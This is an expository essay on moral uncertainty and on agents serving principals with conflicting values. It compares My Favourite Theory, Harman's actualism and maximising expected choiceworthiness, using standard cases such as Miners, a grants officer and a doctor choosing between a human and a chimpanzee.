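# Moral uncertainty and acting for principals with conflicting values

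## The problem of choosing between conflicting values

Moral uncertainty is doubt about which basic moral principles are true, rather than about the facts to which they apply. A morally uncertain person still has to act, even when the principles they find plausible rank the options differently. An agent who works for several people with different values faces a similar problem. Philosophers and economists have proposed competing rules for choosing an option when the rankings conflict.

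Catholic theologians argued over a version of this problem in the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. The Jansenists held that one ought to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. The more permissive Jesuits would allow an act if, for instance, the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The question resurfaced towards the end of the twentieth century, partly in writing on abortion, and has received sustained attention since Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Philosophers now also borrow from theories of voting and bargaining that economists built for groups whose members disagree.

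*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a simple case. Jane intends to give away her fortune but is torn between two moral theories. Under one, the money should go to deworming pills for children far away, and under the other, to soup kitchens in her own town. She has lost a lot of sleep over the question and still cannot tell which theory is right.

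In a variant of the case, the money belongs to two people, each sure of a different one of Jane's theories, who have hired a grants officer to give it away. Even if the officer has no moral doubts herself, she still has to choose between pills and soup. Philosophers disagree about whether her problem is fundamentally the same as Jane's.

### Terms

A *value system* here means any ranking of options, even one as small as "pills above soup kitchens", whether it comes from a moral theory or from a person. A *principal* is a person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. In American law, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency requires that the agent act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control" and that both consent. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) use "agent" and "principal" more broadly.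 Their agent can be anything that follows a policy, such as a robot or a corporation, and their principals can be individuals, companies or states. In their running example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30.

A *credence* is the probability an agent assigns to a claim. Jane might have a credence of 0.6 in the theory that favours the pills. *Choiceworthiness* is the overall strength of the reasons for an option, according to a given theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a woman with £20 who can eat at a pleasant restaurant or buy four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. The nets are far more choiceworthy than the meal according to a theory with strong duties to distant strangers, but the gap shrinks or disappears under a laxer theory.

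Whether the size of the gap between two options is meaningful depends on the theory. Some theories give only an *ordinal scale*, which ranks options from best to worst without measuring the distances between them. On such a theory, scoring three options 1, 0.7 and 0 is equivalent to scoring them 1, 0.2 and 0, because only the order matters. Other theories give an *interval scale*, on which the ratios between differences are also meaningful. If *CW* is one correct set of scores, then *k* × *CW* + *c* is another, for any positive *k* and any *c*. So 1, 0.7 and 0 can become 20, 17 and 10 without any change in meaning, but they cannot become 1, 0.2 and 0.

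An interval scale measures differences within one theory. An *intertheoretic comparison* is a claim that a difference on one theory is larger than, smaller than or equal to a difference on another. Suppose someone can kill one innocent person to save five, and she splits her credence between classical utilitarianism and a theory that forbids killing the innocent. On utilitarianism, refusing to kill means a net loss of four lives. She makes an intertheoretic comparison if she claims that killing is worse on the other theory than that loss is on utilitarianism. Some philosophers doubt that such claims mean anything.

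The last two terms can be defined without a common scale. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that is better on at least one value system and worse on none. Halving the cake is a Pareto improvement on throwing it away. Giving it all to Alice is not a Pareto improvement on halving it, because Bob falls from 20 to 0. An option is *Pareto optimal* when no available change would be a Pareto improvement on it. Halving the cake is Pareto optimal, but so is giving the whole cake to either person, so the standard rules out waste but leaves open most of the question of how to share the cake.

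### Two senses of "should"

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, distinguish two ways of assessing a decision. Their example is a walker who packs waterproofs on a day that stays dry. In one sense she decided wrongly, because she carried the gear for nothing. But if rain was likely enough and she hates getting wet, packing was sensible. They apply the same distinction to morality. An agent *objectively* should do whatever the true moral theory implies, but there also seems to be a sense of "should" that depends on her credences and can guide her while she does not know which theory is true.

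The walker's uncertainty is empirical because she lacks a fact about the weather. The woman with £20 can know everything about restaurants, malaria and bed nets and still be unsure what she owes to strangers. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore split the second sense of "should" in two. Their "subjective should" takes account of only an agent's empirical uncertainty. The "super-subjective should" also takes account of her moral uncertainty, and is the sense that matters for Jane. From here on, "should" has the super-subjective sense unless marked as objective.

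The two senses can differ sharply. In a standard puzzle called Miners, 100 miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and the rescuer thinks each shaft is equally likely.

- If she blocks the shaft that holds the miners, all 100 live.
- If she blocks the empty shaft, the other floods completely and all 100 drown.
- If she blocks neither, both shafts flood in part and 10 miners die.

Blocking neither shaft cannot turn out to be the best option, because blocking the shaft the miners are in would save ten more lives. But blocking either shaft has an even chance of killing all the miners, so the expected number of deaths is 50, compared with 10 if she blocks neither. She should therefore block neither. This means it cannot be generally true that one should do whatever is most likely to be objectively right, since the option she should take has no chance of being objectively right.

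In a Jackson case, according to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the agent should choose a suboptimal option, she knows that it is suboptimal, and any other choice would be unacceptably reckless. The name comes from Frank Jackson, who in 1991 described a doctor choosing between a safe partial remedy and two drugs she can't tell apart, one a perfect cure and the other lethal.

The doubt in Miners is only about where the miners are, so the case does not by itself show anything about moral doubt. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar case that involves moral doubt. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Giving Anne the whole vial would bring her to a welfare level of 50, while giving it to Charlotte would bring her to 100. Splitting it would bring each to 49. Susan is certain that welfare can be added across individuals,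 but thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare.

If Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing, giving Anne the whole vial is worth 50, splitting it is worth 49, and giving it all to Charlotte is worth 0. If Charlotte's welfare counts fully, these options are worth 50, 98 and 100. Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both views, while each of the other options is right on one view and gravely wrong on the other. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be morally reckless of Susan not to split it.

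The example also supports the claim that "should" has two senses. Susan can conclude that she should split the drug without giving up either of her moral views, even though splitting is wrong on both. If "should" had only one sense, her conclusion would contradict both views. However, some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that an agent's moral credences affect what she ought to do.

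### The three-option case

One small example is enough to show that the main proposals disagree. Its scores come from a case by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, but the weights are new.

| | Value system 1 (weight 0.6) | Value system 2 (weight 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 0 |
| Option B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Option C | 0 | 1 |

For Jane, A might be giving everything to deworming, C giving everything to soup kitchens, and B giving to a third charity that is nearly as good as the favourite under each theory. For the grants officer, each column represents the values of one of her two clients.

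Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive such scores from how a theory ranks gambles. B scores 0.7 on value system 1 because, on that system, getting B for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C. An ordinal scale would show only that B is second on both lists, not whether it is nearly as good as the best option or barely better than the worst.

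The range from 0 to 1 is only a convention. Scores of 0, 7 and 10 would describe value system 2 just as well, but they would give it ten times as much weight in each row's total. Any rule that adds up the rows therefore needs a reason for choosing one scale over another.

All three options are Pareto optimal, so unanimity cannot decide between them. It does rule out tossing a fair coin between A and C, which has an expected score of 0.5 on each value system, because B scores higher on both. Biasing the coin to match the weights, so that A comes up 60 per cent of the time, gives expected scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and B still scores higher on both. Beyond that, the proposals lead to different choices.

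The *weight* of a value system is how much it counts in the decision, and it has a different source in each form of the problem. Jane's weights are her credences, which she arrives at by thinking about ethics and can get wrong. MacAskill and colleagues warn against giving nearly all of one's credence to one theory, partly because psychology experiments have found that people who claim to be 98 per cent certain of something are wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Those experiments concern questions with checkable answers, so extending the result to ethics is an inference, though a reasonable one given how widely the overconfidence appears. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether Jane should use the credences she actually has or the ones her evidence supports.

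The grants officer's weights are shares of influence that somebody has to set. A 60:40 split might reflect what each client paid in, or just the bargain they struck. In Critch and Russell's model, the principals agree on a policy before the agent starts work, including how much the agent will prioritise each of them. Critch and Russell show that one can treat these weights mathematically as if they were the agent's own subjective probabilities, but Alice and Bob can't work out from this what the weights ought to be.

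### Tests for a rule

Writers on the subject judge rules largely by their verdicts on cases, and the cases tend to press the same few demands.

The least controversial principle is respect for unanimity. MacAskill and colleagues describe a diner who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but is not sure. The risotto is better on one of her views and worse on neither, so she should order it. By the same principle, an agent with several principals should not pass up a Pareto improvement.

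Giving each moral theory control of a share of one's resources equal to one's credence in it, as many donors seem to do, can lead to an outcome that all of those theories rank last. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who are sympathetic to this rule, test it on a case with two flooding shafts, one holding 10 giraffes and the other 20 canaries. The rescuer has equal credence in a theory that puts the canaries first and one that puts the giraffes first. If she divides her bricks between the shafts, the debris makes the flood worse and every animal dies.

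Most writers also want a rule to take account of the stakes. Suppose someone has 60 per cent credence that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent credence that it is on a par with cannibalism, and she only slightly prefers the taste of meat. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that she may well do best to refrain, even though she thinks it more likely that eating meat is fine. The verdict is compelling, but it depends on an intertheoretic comparison, because it treats the possible wrong on one view as large compared with a slight preference on the other. Anyone who rejects such comparisons has to reject this version of the test or find another way to express what is at stake.

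A rule's advice should not depend on how one counts theories, either. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who could kill one person to save ten. She has 40 per cent credence in a theory that forbids it and 60 per cent in utilitarianism, which permits it. Then she learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions, both of which permit the killing, and she gives each 30 per cent. She now has more credence in the theory that forbids killing than in any other single theory, but she has learned nothing that bears on whether to kill. A rule that reverses its advice at this point does so only because she has divided her credence differently. Under the corresponding requirement, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call clone independence, dividing one's credence in a theory among identical copies of it should make no difference.

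Finally, the advice has to be usable. One reason to want a "should" that depends on credences is that "do what the true theory implies" does not help someone who does not know which theory is true. Dividing resources by credence gives Jane a clear instruction, but it does not help a bystander who must either push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers or leave him alone, because there is no way to push him 10 per cent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that nobody can treat all the decisions of a lifetime as one choice, so a rule is of little practical use unless it gives much the same answers when an agent takes her decisions a few at a time as when she considers them all together.

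## Acting on a single value system

The simplest response to a conflict between value systems is to act on one and ignore the others. In the three-option case, that means choosing A or C, but never B, which ranks second under both. Philosophers have defended two such rules for moral uncertainty. One is to follow whichever moral theory is true, whatever one's credences. The other, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory one finds most probable. An agent with several principals can likewise obey only one, or rank them by priority.

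### Following the true theory

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that a person's moral credences usually have no bearing on what she should do, even in the sense of "should" that takes account of her whole state of mind. She rejects the argument that moral uncertainty should be treated like ordinary risk. On that argument, someone who is 90 per cent sure that an act is a minor duty, but sees a 10 per cent chance that it is gravely wrong, has good reason to refrain, just as a homeowner has good reason to buy fire insurance although she believes that her house will not burn down.

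On Harman's view, which she calls *actualism*, what a person should do depends on the true moral theory and on her beliefs about the facts. In Harman's example, Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is a cure, but it is poison. Given what Anne believed, she did what she should have done, and she is not to blame for poisoning him. If value system 1 is the true theory, Jane should choose A, even if her credence in that theory is only 0.1.

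Harman's main argument concerns blame. She holds that people are to blame for an act only if they should not have done it, given everything they believed. If moral credences settled what people should do, then someone certain of a false moral theory should do whatever it required, and would be blameless for doing so. Harman thinks false moral views do not excuse people in this way, though she grants the point is controversial.

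Harman describes Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people when the family's finances are at risk. He would be ashamed to refuse. Max knows that his victims are innocent, and Harman thinks this is enough to make him blameworthy. He does not care enough about what actually matters morally, whereas Anne cares about it but does not know a fact about the bottle.

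Harman thinks that blaming Max only for forming his beliefs carelessly greatly understates what he has done. It also assumes that careful people don't end up with terrible moral views. But Max may have thought about ethics as much as most people do, heard the usual objections and concluded that his critics had fallen for a "wimpy" morality.

Her next case involves doubt instead of certainty. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a conservative speaker, he has 10 per cent credence that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, a rule that weights stakes by credence requires him to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach Sue. If he refused out of moral caution, Sue could reasonably resent it even if she knew his reason.

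Actualism can still recommend caution where it seems right. In one of Harman's examples, Barbara has promised to practise her shooting, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She should not shoot, because she might kill someone. Harman also imagines Bernard, an American slaveholder in the early 1800s who is 90 per cent sure that he must beat disobedient slaves and 10 per cent sure that doing so is deeply wrong. In Harman's view, he should stop because he knows he is beating captive people, and his moral doubts give him no further reason to stop.

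These verdicts are persuasive partly because Harman's readers already know which of Bob's and Bernard's moral views are false. That makes the cases a poor guide to Susan's choice between the human patient and the chimpanzee, where a reader may be as unsure as she is. Actualism implies that there is something Susan should do, but she has no way of finding out what it is.

### Caring about morality in the abstract

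A second objection to moral hedging, the practice of giving weight to less probable theories when their stakes are high, concerns motives. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) denies that moral recklessness is wrong. In a passage that Tarsney (2017) quotes in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Weatherson says that a driver who runs a red light acts wrongly even if she hits nobody, because she endangers people. He thinks that someone who eats meat while suspecting that it may be wrong does act wrongly if it really is wrong, but that the probability alone should not change what she does.

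Weatherson argues that people who tried to avoid moral recklessness would need an unattractive motive. They would avoid meat because they wanted to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turned out to be, and not because they cared about animals. He calls this "moral fetishism", a term he takes from Michael Smith. Smith drew on Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. Williams thinks the man has had "one thought too many" if he first has to satisfy himself that morality permits him to save his wife. Brian Hedden has supported Weatherson's argument and holds that no interesting sense of "ought" depends on moral uncertainty.

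Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, denies both that hedging requires this motive and that the motive is bad. He adds that whether someone should hedge does not depend on how good her motive is. This last point seems right, because people can do what they should for poor reasons. Even if every hedger had an unattractive character, hedging might still be the best response to moral doubt.

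Tarsney also doubts that the motive is as strange as it sounds. A person can be moved by morality without telling herself so, just as a pilot can run through her safety checks out of concern for her passengers without thinking of them at each step. Someone who returns an overgenerous tax refund "because it was the right thing to do" seems admirable. Weatherson accepts that he has to treat people who describe themselves this way as mistaken about their own motives, which is a strong claim to make about such an ordinary remark.

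### Why moral beliefs might matter

Harman expects her opponents to say that they are using a different sense of "should", one that depends only on moral beliefs. She accepts that this sense exists but thinks it is of no interest. In her example, Nora knows that scientists agree the earth is more than 6,000 years old, and also knows that Tom says it is not. One can ask what Nora should believe based only on what Tom says, but Harman sees no reason to ask this.

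Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, agrees about Nora, but he thinks that the probabilities of moral theories matter in a way that Tom's opinion does not. Someone who wants to act well but does not know which act is right can only make her best attempt at doing the right one, and to work out what that attempt is, she has to consider how likely each theory is to be true.

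In Bob's case, Sepielli separates a person's own credence from what he calls epistemic probability. Epistemic probability is roughly what people assert when they say "there is a 10 per cent chance that P", while "I am 10 per cent confident that P" reports their credence. The two can differ, just as Bob can believe P when P is false. On Sepielli's version of the view, what Bob should do depends on the epistemic probability that women have a "proper role" which excludes driving. Sepielli puts that at about zero, so Bob's doubts do not make it right to refuse.

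This avoids the unwelcome verdict, but it makes the rule less useful to Bob. He thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the speaker is right, so if he applies the rule himself he will still refuse to teach Sue. An adviser with better moral judgment could correct him, but the correction would then come from the adviser's judgment rather than from the rule.

Harman also compares acting with believing. In Harman's example, Mary is convinced that a faulty way of reasoning is sound, and it leads her to a conclusion that her evidence does not support. Her confidence in the method does not mean she should believe the conclusion. Harman argues that, similarly, confidence in a moral theory does not mean a person should follow it.

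Sepielli accepts that thinking cannot make bad reasoning good, but he distinguishes two standards for what a person should do. By the first, it depends on the probabilities of the facts and on the true moral theory, as Harman says. By the second, it depends on the probabilities of the moral theories. Sepielli gives no overall verdict when the two standards conflict, because he thinks the conflict never arises from the agent's own point of view. If she is certain of a theory, she follows it and takes herself to meet both standards. If she is uncertain, she cannot use the first. By Sepielli's own account, his main remaining disagreement with Harman is over whether the second standard is important.

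Tarsney defends the importance of moral beliefs by appeal to rationality. He starts from the *enkratic principle*, roughly the idea that a rational person does what she justifiably believes she ought to do. In his example, Simon believes that he ought to fast and repent in the desert, but also that endless partying would best satisfy his desires. If Simon parties, he won't be able to justify his choice even to himself. Tarsney takes this to show that fasting fits better with Simon's overall state of mind and is therefore more rational. If moral beliefs were irrelevant and utilitarianism were correct, a Kantian's certainty that she must tell a harsh truth would give her no reason to tell it.

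The simple version of the principle fails when a belief is less than certain. Tarsney borrows a case from Ralph Wedgwood in which someone is 99.9 per cent confident that an option will save one life and do nothing else of moral importance, but sees a 0.1 per cent chance that it will kill a million people. She believes that she ought to take the option, since it will probably turn out best, but taking it would be absurd. A plausible principle must therefore let small risks override a belief about what is best, at least where the doubt is about facts.

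Tarsney extends the point to moral doubt by imagining a ruler of the world who is evenly divided between two theories. On one, what matters is people's average pleasure, and on the other it is how far they develop their abilities. One social scheme scores 100 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 100, and a third scores 95 on both. Almost everyone would choose the third and would think they had a reason to, although it is certain not to be the best, whichever theory is true. The case has the same structure as Miners and raises the same problem for a rule that requires the best option, because the ruler could follow that rule only by luck.

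These arguments give good reason to think that moral doubt affects what it is rational to do. They do not show that Harman is wrong about blame, and Tarsney does not claim that they do. Max could be acting rationally, given his convictions, and still be to blame for killing people. Harman would object that people can't be to blame for doing what they should in light of everything they believe. But this is harder to accept for Max, who has the facts right, than for Anne, who misreads them.

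Anyone who thinks that moral credences matter also faces a regress. A person can be unsure how to act under moral uncertainty, then unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on without end. Tarsney stops the regress by treating the enkratic principle as binding on every rational agent, whatever she believes about it. Sepielli hopes that the different levels will often favour the same option. He is far more confident in hedging than in following the most probable theory, so if hedging favours an option, following his most probable rule favours it too. Hedging between the rules also favours it, provided that their stakes are similar. He can then be sure what to do without being sure which rule is correct. Sepielli admits that such agreement is harder to reach when there are many rules and many options.

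### My Favourite Theory

Someone can accept that her moral credences matter without wanting to combine scores from different theories. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a rule for such a person in 2014. As Gustafsson (2022) states it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, an option is acceptable if some theory permits it and the agent has no more credence in any other theory. Under this rule, Jane should choose A because she has 0.6 credence in value system 1, even if B scores 0.99 on both value systems.

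Many people already deal with moral doubt in roughly this way. They call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to do what that theory prescribes. The rule also requires little information. Jane only has to know which theory she finds most probable and which option it ranks first. An ordinal scale is therefore enough, and she never has to make intertheoretic comparisons.

The rule has a problem with how to count theories, as in Sophie's case from the previous section. If Jane notices that value system 1 has two nearly identical versions, both of which rank A first, and gives each a credence of 0.3, then value system 2 becomes her favourite at 0.4, and under the rule she should switch to C.

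Gustafsson and Torpman answer by treating two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if the agent is certain that she will never face a choice on which their prescriptions differ. If Jane is certain of this for the two versions of value system 1, they count as one theory with credence 0.6, and she should choose A after all.

But the versions may well differ on some choices. William MacAskill's counterexample involves someone who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but is unsure how much more they matter. Suppose she has 3 per cent credence in utilitarianism and divides the other 97 per cent equally among fifty versions of prioritarianism, so that each gets 1.94 per cent. The versions count as separate theories because they differ on some choices that she may face one day. Utilitarianism is then her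 favourite theory, and she should follow it today even if doing so is wrong according to all fifty versions of prioritarianism.

Gustafsson replies that this objection must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, a rule known as My Favourite Option. That rule would tell the near-certain prioritarian to follow the fifty versions, but it can also lead an agent through a cycle of choices that leaves her worse off. The second is that the fifty versions belong together. Gustafsson argues that there must then be some principled way of grouping theories, which My Favourite Theory can adopt. He also suggests that a bias against theories with an arbitrary element, such as the exact extra weight for the worse off, may be justified.

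The second reply would work if someone supplied the principle, but the one that Gustafsson and Torpman proposed has an odd consequence. Jane might learn that she will never face a future choice on which the two versions of value system 1 disagree. The versions would then merge, and her advice about today's donation would change from C to A, although the news had nothing to do with today's options.

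The more common objection is that the rule ignores stakes. Gustafsson illustrates it with a choice between two options. With credences of 0.51 and 0.49 in the two theories, his case looks like this:

| | Theory 1 (credence 0.51) | Theory 2 (credence 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 5 | 1 |
| Second option | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory selects the first option, which scores 1 point higher than the second on theory 1 but 3 points lower on theory 2. It would still select the first option if that option's score on theory 2 fell from 1 to minus one million. Its main rival, maximising expected choiceworthiness, selects the second option, which has an expected score of 4, compared with 3.04 for the first.

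Defenders answer that the objection assumes the theories share a common unit, but moral theories typically provide no way to convert between their units. Theory 2's scores could just as well be 0.1 and 0.4. The expected scores would then be about 2.60 and 2.24, and the first option would win. Even a score of minus one million shows only that the loss is enormous compared with other differences on theory 2. Gustafsson mentions total and average utilitarianism as a real example. In a population of eight billion, adding eight billion units of well-being raises the average by one unit, so treating a unit of total well-being as equal to a unit of average well-being would leave average utilitarianism with almost no influence.

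This reply is strong when two theories have little in common, but some theories share a unit. Susan's two views agree on the value of Anne's welfare and differ only on whether the chimpanzee's counts. If Susan thinks it 51 per cent likely that the chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing, then under My Favourite Theory she should give Anne the whole vial. She gains 1 if its welfare does count for nothing and loses 48 if it doesn't. Because both amounts are in the same units, defenders can't dismiss the comparison as meaningless.

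Gustafsson describes a modified rule from Tarsney that would handle this case. The agent first combines theories wherever their content gives a clear basis for comparison, and then follows the most plausible group. Susan's views would form a single group, and she would split the drug. The fifty versions of prioritarianism would probably form a group too. However, the agent has to add up scores within each group, which the unmodified rule avoids. Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory for a different reason, which concerns plans that cover several choices.

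### Obeying one principal

Harman's view has no obvious counterpart for the grants officer, because her clients want different things and neither has to be mistaken about anything. The counterpart of My Favourite Theory is to obey whichever client has more weight. The officer then chooses A, and the client with 40 per cent of the weight gets his worst outcome.

The counting problem also reappears. Suppose the first client dies and leaves her 60 per cent share equally to two heirs, who both want the money to go to deworming pills. Each heir has 30 per cent, so the second client now has the largest share and the officer should give everything to soup kitchens. A fixed order of priority avoids this, because dividing a share does not change who comes first.

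Under a strict order, the officer follows the first client whenever that client has a preference, and turns to the second only to break ties. This is slightly better than ignoring the second client. Suppose a new option, D, scored 1 for the first client and 0.5 for the second. An officer who obeyed only the first client would have no reason to prefer D to A, but an officer using a strict order would choose D. However, the first client's smallest preference still outweighs the second's strongest, so she would choose A over an option that scored 0.99 for both.

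A strict order has practical advantages. Both clients can predict whose wishes will prevail, and neither can gain by exaggerating how much they care, because the officer never measures strength of preference. Responsibility is also fairly clear, since everyone can see who made the decision if the first client insists on a grant that turns out badly.

In a single choice, acting on one value system disadvantages only the client who comes second. If the officer chose B instead of A, the first client would lose 0.3 and the second would gain 0.7. The first client has no reason of her own to agree to that. A is also Pareto optimal, so the officer has not passed up any option that both clients would prefer.

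She may do so if she follows standing instructions instead of asking what the first client wants each time. For example, if the first client has told her to fund only overseas charities, and a local charity then opens that both clients would rate above the pills, she will turn it down if she sticks to the instruction. She could avoid the loss by asking the first client again, but each exception to the instruction makes her decisions harder to predict.

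Letting clients take turns having priority can also leave both worse off than a compromise would. Suppose the officer has two equal funds to give away, and each client decides where one of them goes. The first client chooses A and the second chooses C. If scores add up across the funds, each client ends with a total of 1. If the officer had chosen B for both funds, each would have had 1.4.

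## Maximising expected choiceworthiness

To be able to choose option B, an agent needs a rule that combines the scores from different theories. The best-known such rule is *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, or MEC. Under MEC, she chooses the option with the highest average score, with each theory's score weighted by her credence in that theory. Ted Lockhart and Andrew Sepielli defended rules of this type. MacAskill and colleagues use MEC by default and depart from it only when the theories do not supply enough information to apply it.

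The expected choiceworthiness of an option *O* is

EC(*O*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ × *CW*ᵢ(*O*)

where *p*ᵢ is the agent's credence in theory *i*, *CW*ᵢ(*O*) is the score of *O* on that theory, and Σᵢ is the instruction to add up the products for all the theories.

In the three-option case, A has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60. The same sum gives 0.70 for B and 0.40 for C, so Jane should choose B. However, the totals change if she uses the equally correct scores of 0, 7 and 10 for value system 2:

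| | Original scores | Value system 2 multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Option B | 0.70 | 3.22 |
| Option C | 0.40 | 4.00 |

C now wins, although Jane's credences and both rankings are the same as before. If she multiplies value system 2's scores by *k*, A wins when *k* is below about 0.64, C wins when it is above 3.5, and B wins in between. To use MEC, she needs to know how a unit on one value system compares with a unit on the other. She does not need a common zero point, because adding 100 to every score on value system 2 would add 40 to each option's total and leave their order unchanged.

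### Stakes and the counting of theories

The main attraction of MEC is that it takes account of how much is at stake on each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's meat-eater has a 40 per cent credence that eating meat is on a par with cannibalism. Suppose that she loses 1 unit by giving up meat if eating it is fine, and that eating it is worse by *w* units if it is wrong. The expected loss is 0.6 from abstaining and 0.4 × *w* from eating meat, so she should abstain if *w* is more than 1.5. It surely is, since the 1 unit represents only a slightly nicer dinner and *w* represents something comparable to cannibalism.

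MEC also gives the intuitive verdict about Susan, the doctor with a human patient and a chimpanzee. Splitting the drug has an expected value of 73.5, compared with 50 for giving the whole vial to either patient. She should split it if she is between about 4 and 98 per cent sure that the chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing.

Dividing a theory into versions does not change an option's total unless the versions assign different scores. If Jane splits value system 1 into two identical copies with a credence of 0.3 each, each copy contributes 0.3 to option A's total, which remains 0.60. The near-certain prioritarian from the previous section can add up the contributions of her fifty versions without deciding whether they are one theory or fifty.

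The rule can be demanding because it is sensitive to stakes. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries must give away much of their income, and that failing to do so is as bad as walking past a drowning child. Even someone who rejects his argument should have some credence in its conclusion. If giving is permissible whether or not he is right, she may seem to have nothing to lose, morally, by giving.

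MacAskill and colleagues think this argument is too quick. If Singer is wrong, giving may be slightly worse than spending the money on oneself or one's family, so the size of her credence matters. They use a figure of $3,200 for saving a child's life, which comes from the charity evaluator GiveWell. They think it would be clearly wrong to refuse to pay that much to remove even a one-in-ten chance of a child drowning. The wrong of not giving if Singer is right is then at least ten times the loss from giving if he is wrong, so someone with 10 per cent credence in his view should give. They are much less sure that it would be wrong to refuse when the chance is one in a hundred. If removing that chance is not worth $3,200, someone with less than 1 per cent credence in Singer's view may keep the money.

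They also argue that one cannot reject MEC merely because it sometimes requires large sacrifices. If a moral theory seems too demanding, that is already a reason to have less credence in it, so using the same point against MEC would count it twice.

### The analogy with factual doubt

The standard rule for factual doubt is to maximise expected value, the average of an option's possible values weighted by their probabilities. MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral doubt calls for the same treatment. A person should decide in the same way whether she is unsure about biology, history or something she could work out by reflection alone, so it would be arbitrary to make an exception only for moral propositions. Sepielli made a similar argument earlier, in his 2010 doctoral thesis.

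Moral uncertainty may differ from empirical uncertainty because basic moral truths are necessary. There is a chance of rain tomorrow, but it sounds odd to speak of a chance that utilitarianism is true. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a bet that pays $1 if the 1,000th digit of π is a 7. The digit is necessarily what it is, but someone who has not worked it out should think each of the ten digits equally likely, so 10 cents is a fair price for the bet. Standard probability theory cannot describe this person's uncertainty, because it gives every necessary truth a probability of 1. MacAskill and colleagues do not solve this problem, but they point out that it arises for mathematics whatever one thinks about ethics.

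Their other example is a diner who is certain that she must not eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons in the morally relevant sense. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which capacities make something a person. If only factual doubt mattered, it could be extremely important for her to find out which kind of doubt she had before she ordered, which MacAskill and colleagues find bizarre. The example is a real difficulty for Harman's view, because people often cannot separate their moral doubts from their factual ones.

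### Riedener's argument from axioms

Riedener (2021) defends MEC without relying on the analogy. He sets out conditions that a ranking of options under moral uncertainty should meet, and proves that any ranking that meets them orders options by a weighted sum. His argument covers only theories about which outcomes are better than others, so it excludes theories of duty that do not take this form.

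Riedener's rankings apply to *prospects*, which assign probabilities to outcomes and, when the agent is morally unsure, to theories as well. Four of his conditions come from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
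- *Independence*: if X is better than Y, then a gamble between X and Z is better than a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

He adds a Pareto condition. If two prospects are equally good on every theory with some probability, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good on all those theories and better on some, it is better overall.

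The proof starts with the individual theories. If a theory's ranking meets the first four conditions, one can assign scores to outcomes so that the theory ranks prospects by expected score. These scores are fixed apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The agent's overall ranking has to meet the same four conditions. She therefore ranks prospects by the expected value of some set of scores, one for each combination of a theory and an outcome. At this stage, her scores need not be related to the theories. She could reverse value system 2, scoring its best outcome lowest, and still meet all four conditions.

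The Pareto condition rules out such an agent. If an agent satisfies the condition, her scores under each theory must match that theory's own scores, though the zero and unit may differ. She therefore maximises a weighted sum of the theories' scores, where each theory's weight is its probability multiplied by some positive constant for that theory.

Riedener removes the constants by defining what it means to compare theories. Two differences in value on different theories are equal if they count equally in the correct overall ranking when the theories are equally probable. With units chosen this way, every constant is 1 and the rule is MEC. The proof resembles a theorem about individuals and society that John Harsanyi published in 1955.

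The result shows what is wrong with some rival rules. My Favourite Theory violates the Pareto condition, because it treats two options as equal whenever they tie on the favourite theory, even if one is better on another theory. Letting a second theory break ties would fix this, but Riedener shows in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020) that the repaired rule violates Continuity. Suppose that X and Y tie on the favourite theory and are both better than Z, while on the second theory X is better than Y, and Y and Z tie. The repaired rule ranks X first, Y second and Z last. But any gamble between X and Z is worse than Y on the favourite theory, however small the chance of Z, so no such gamble can rank above Y.

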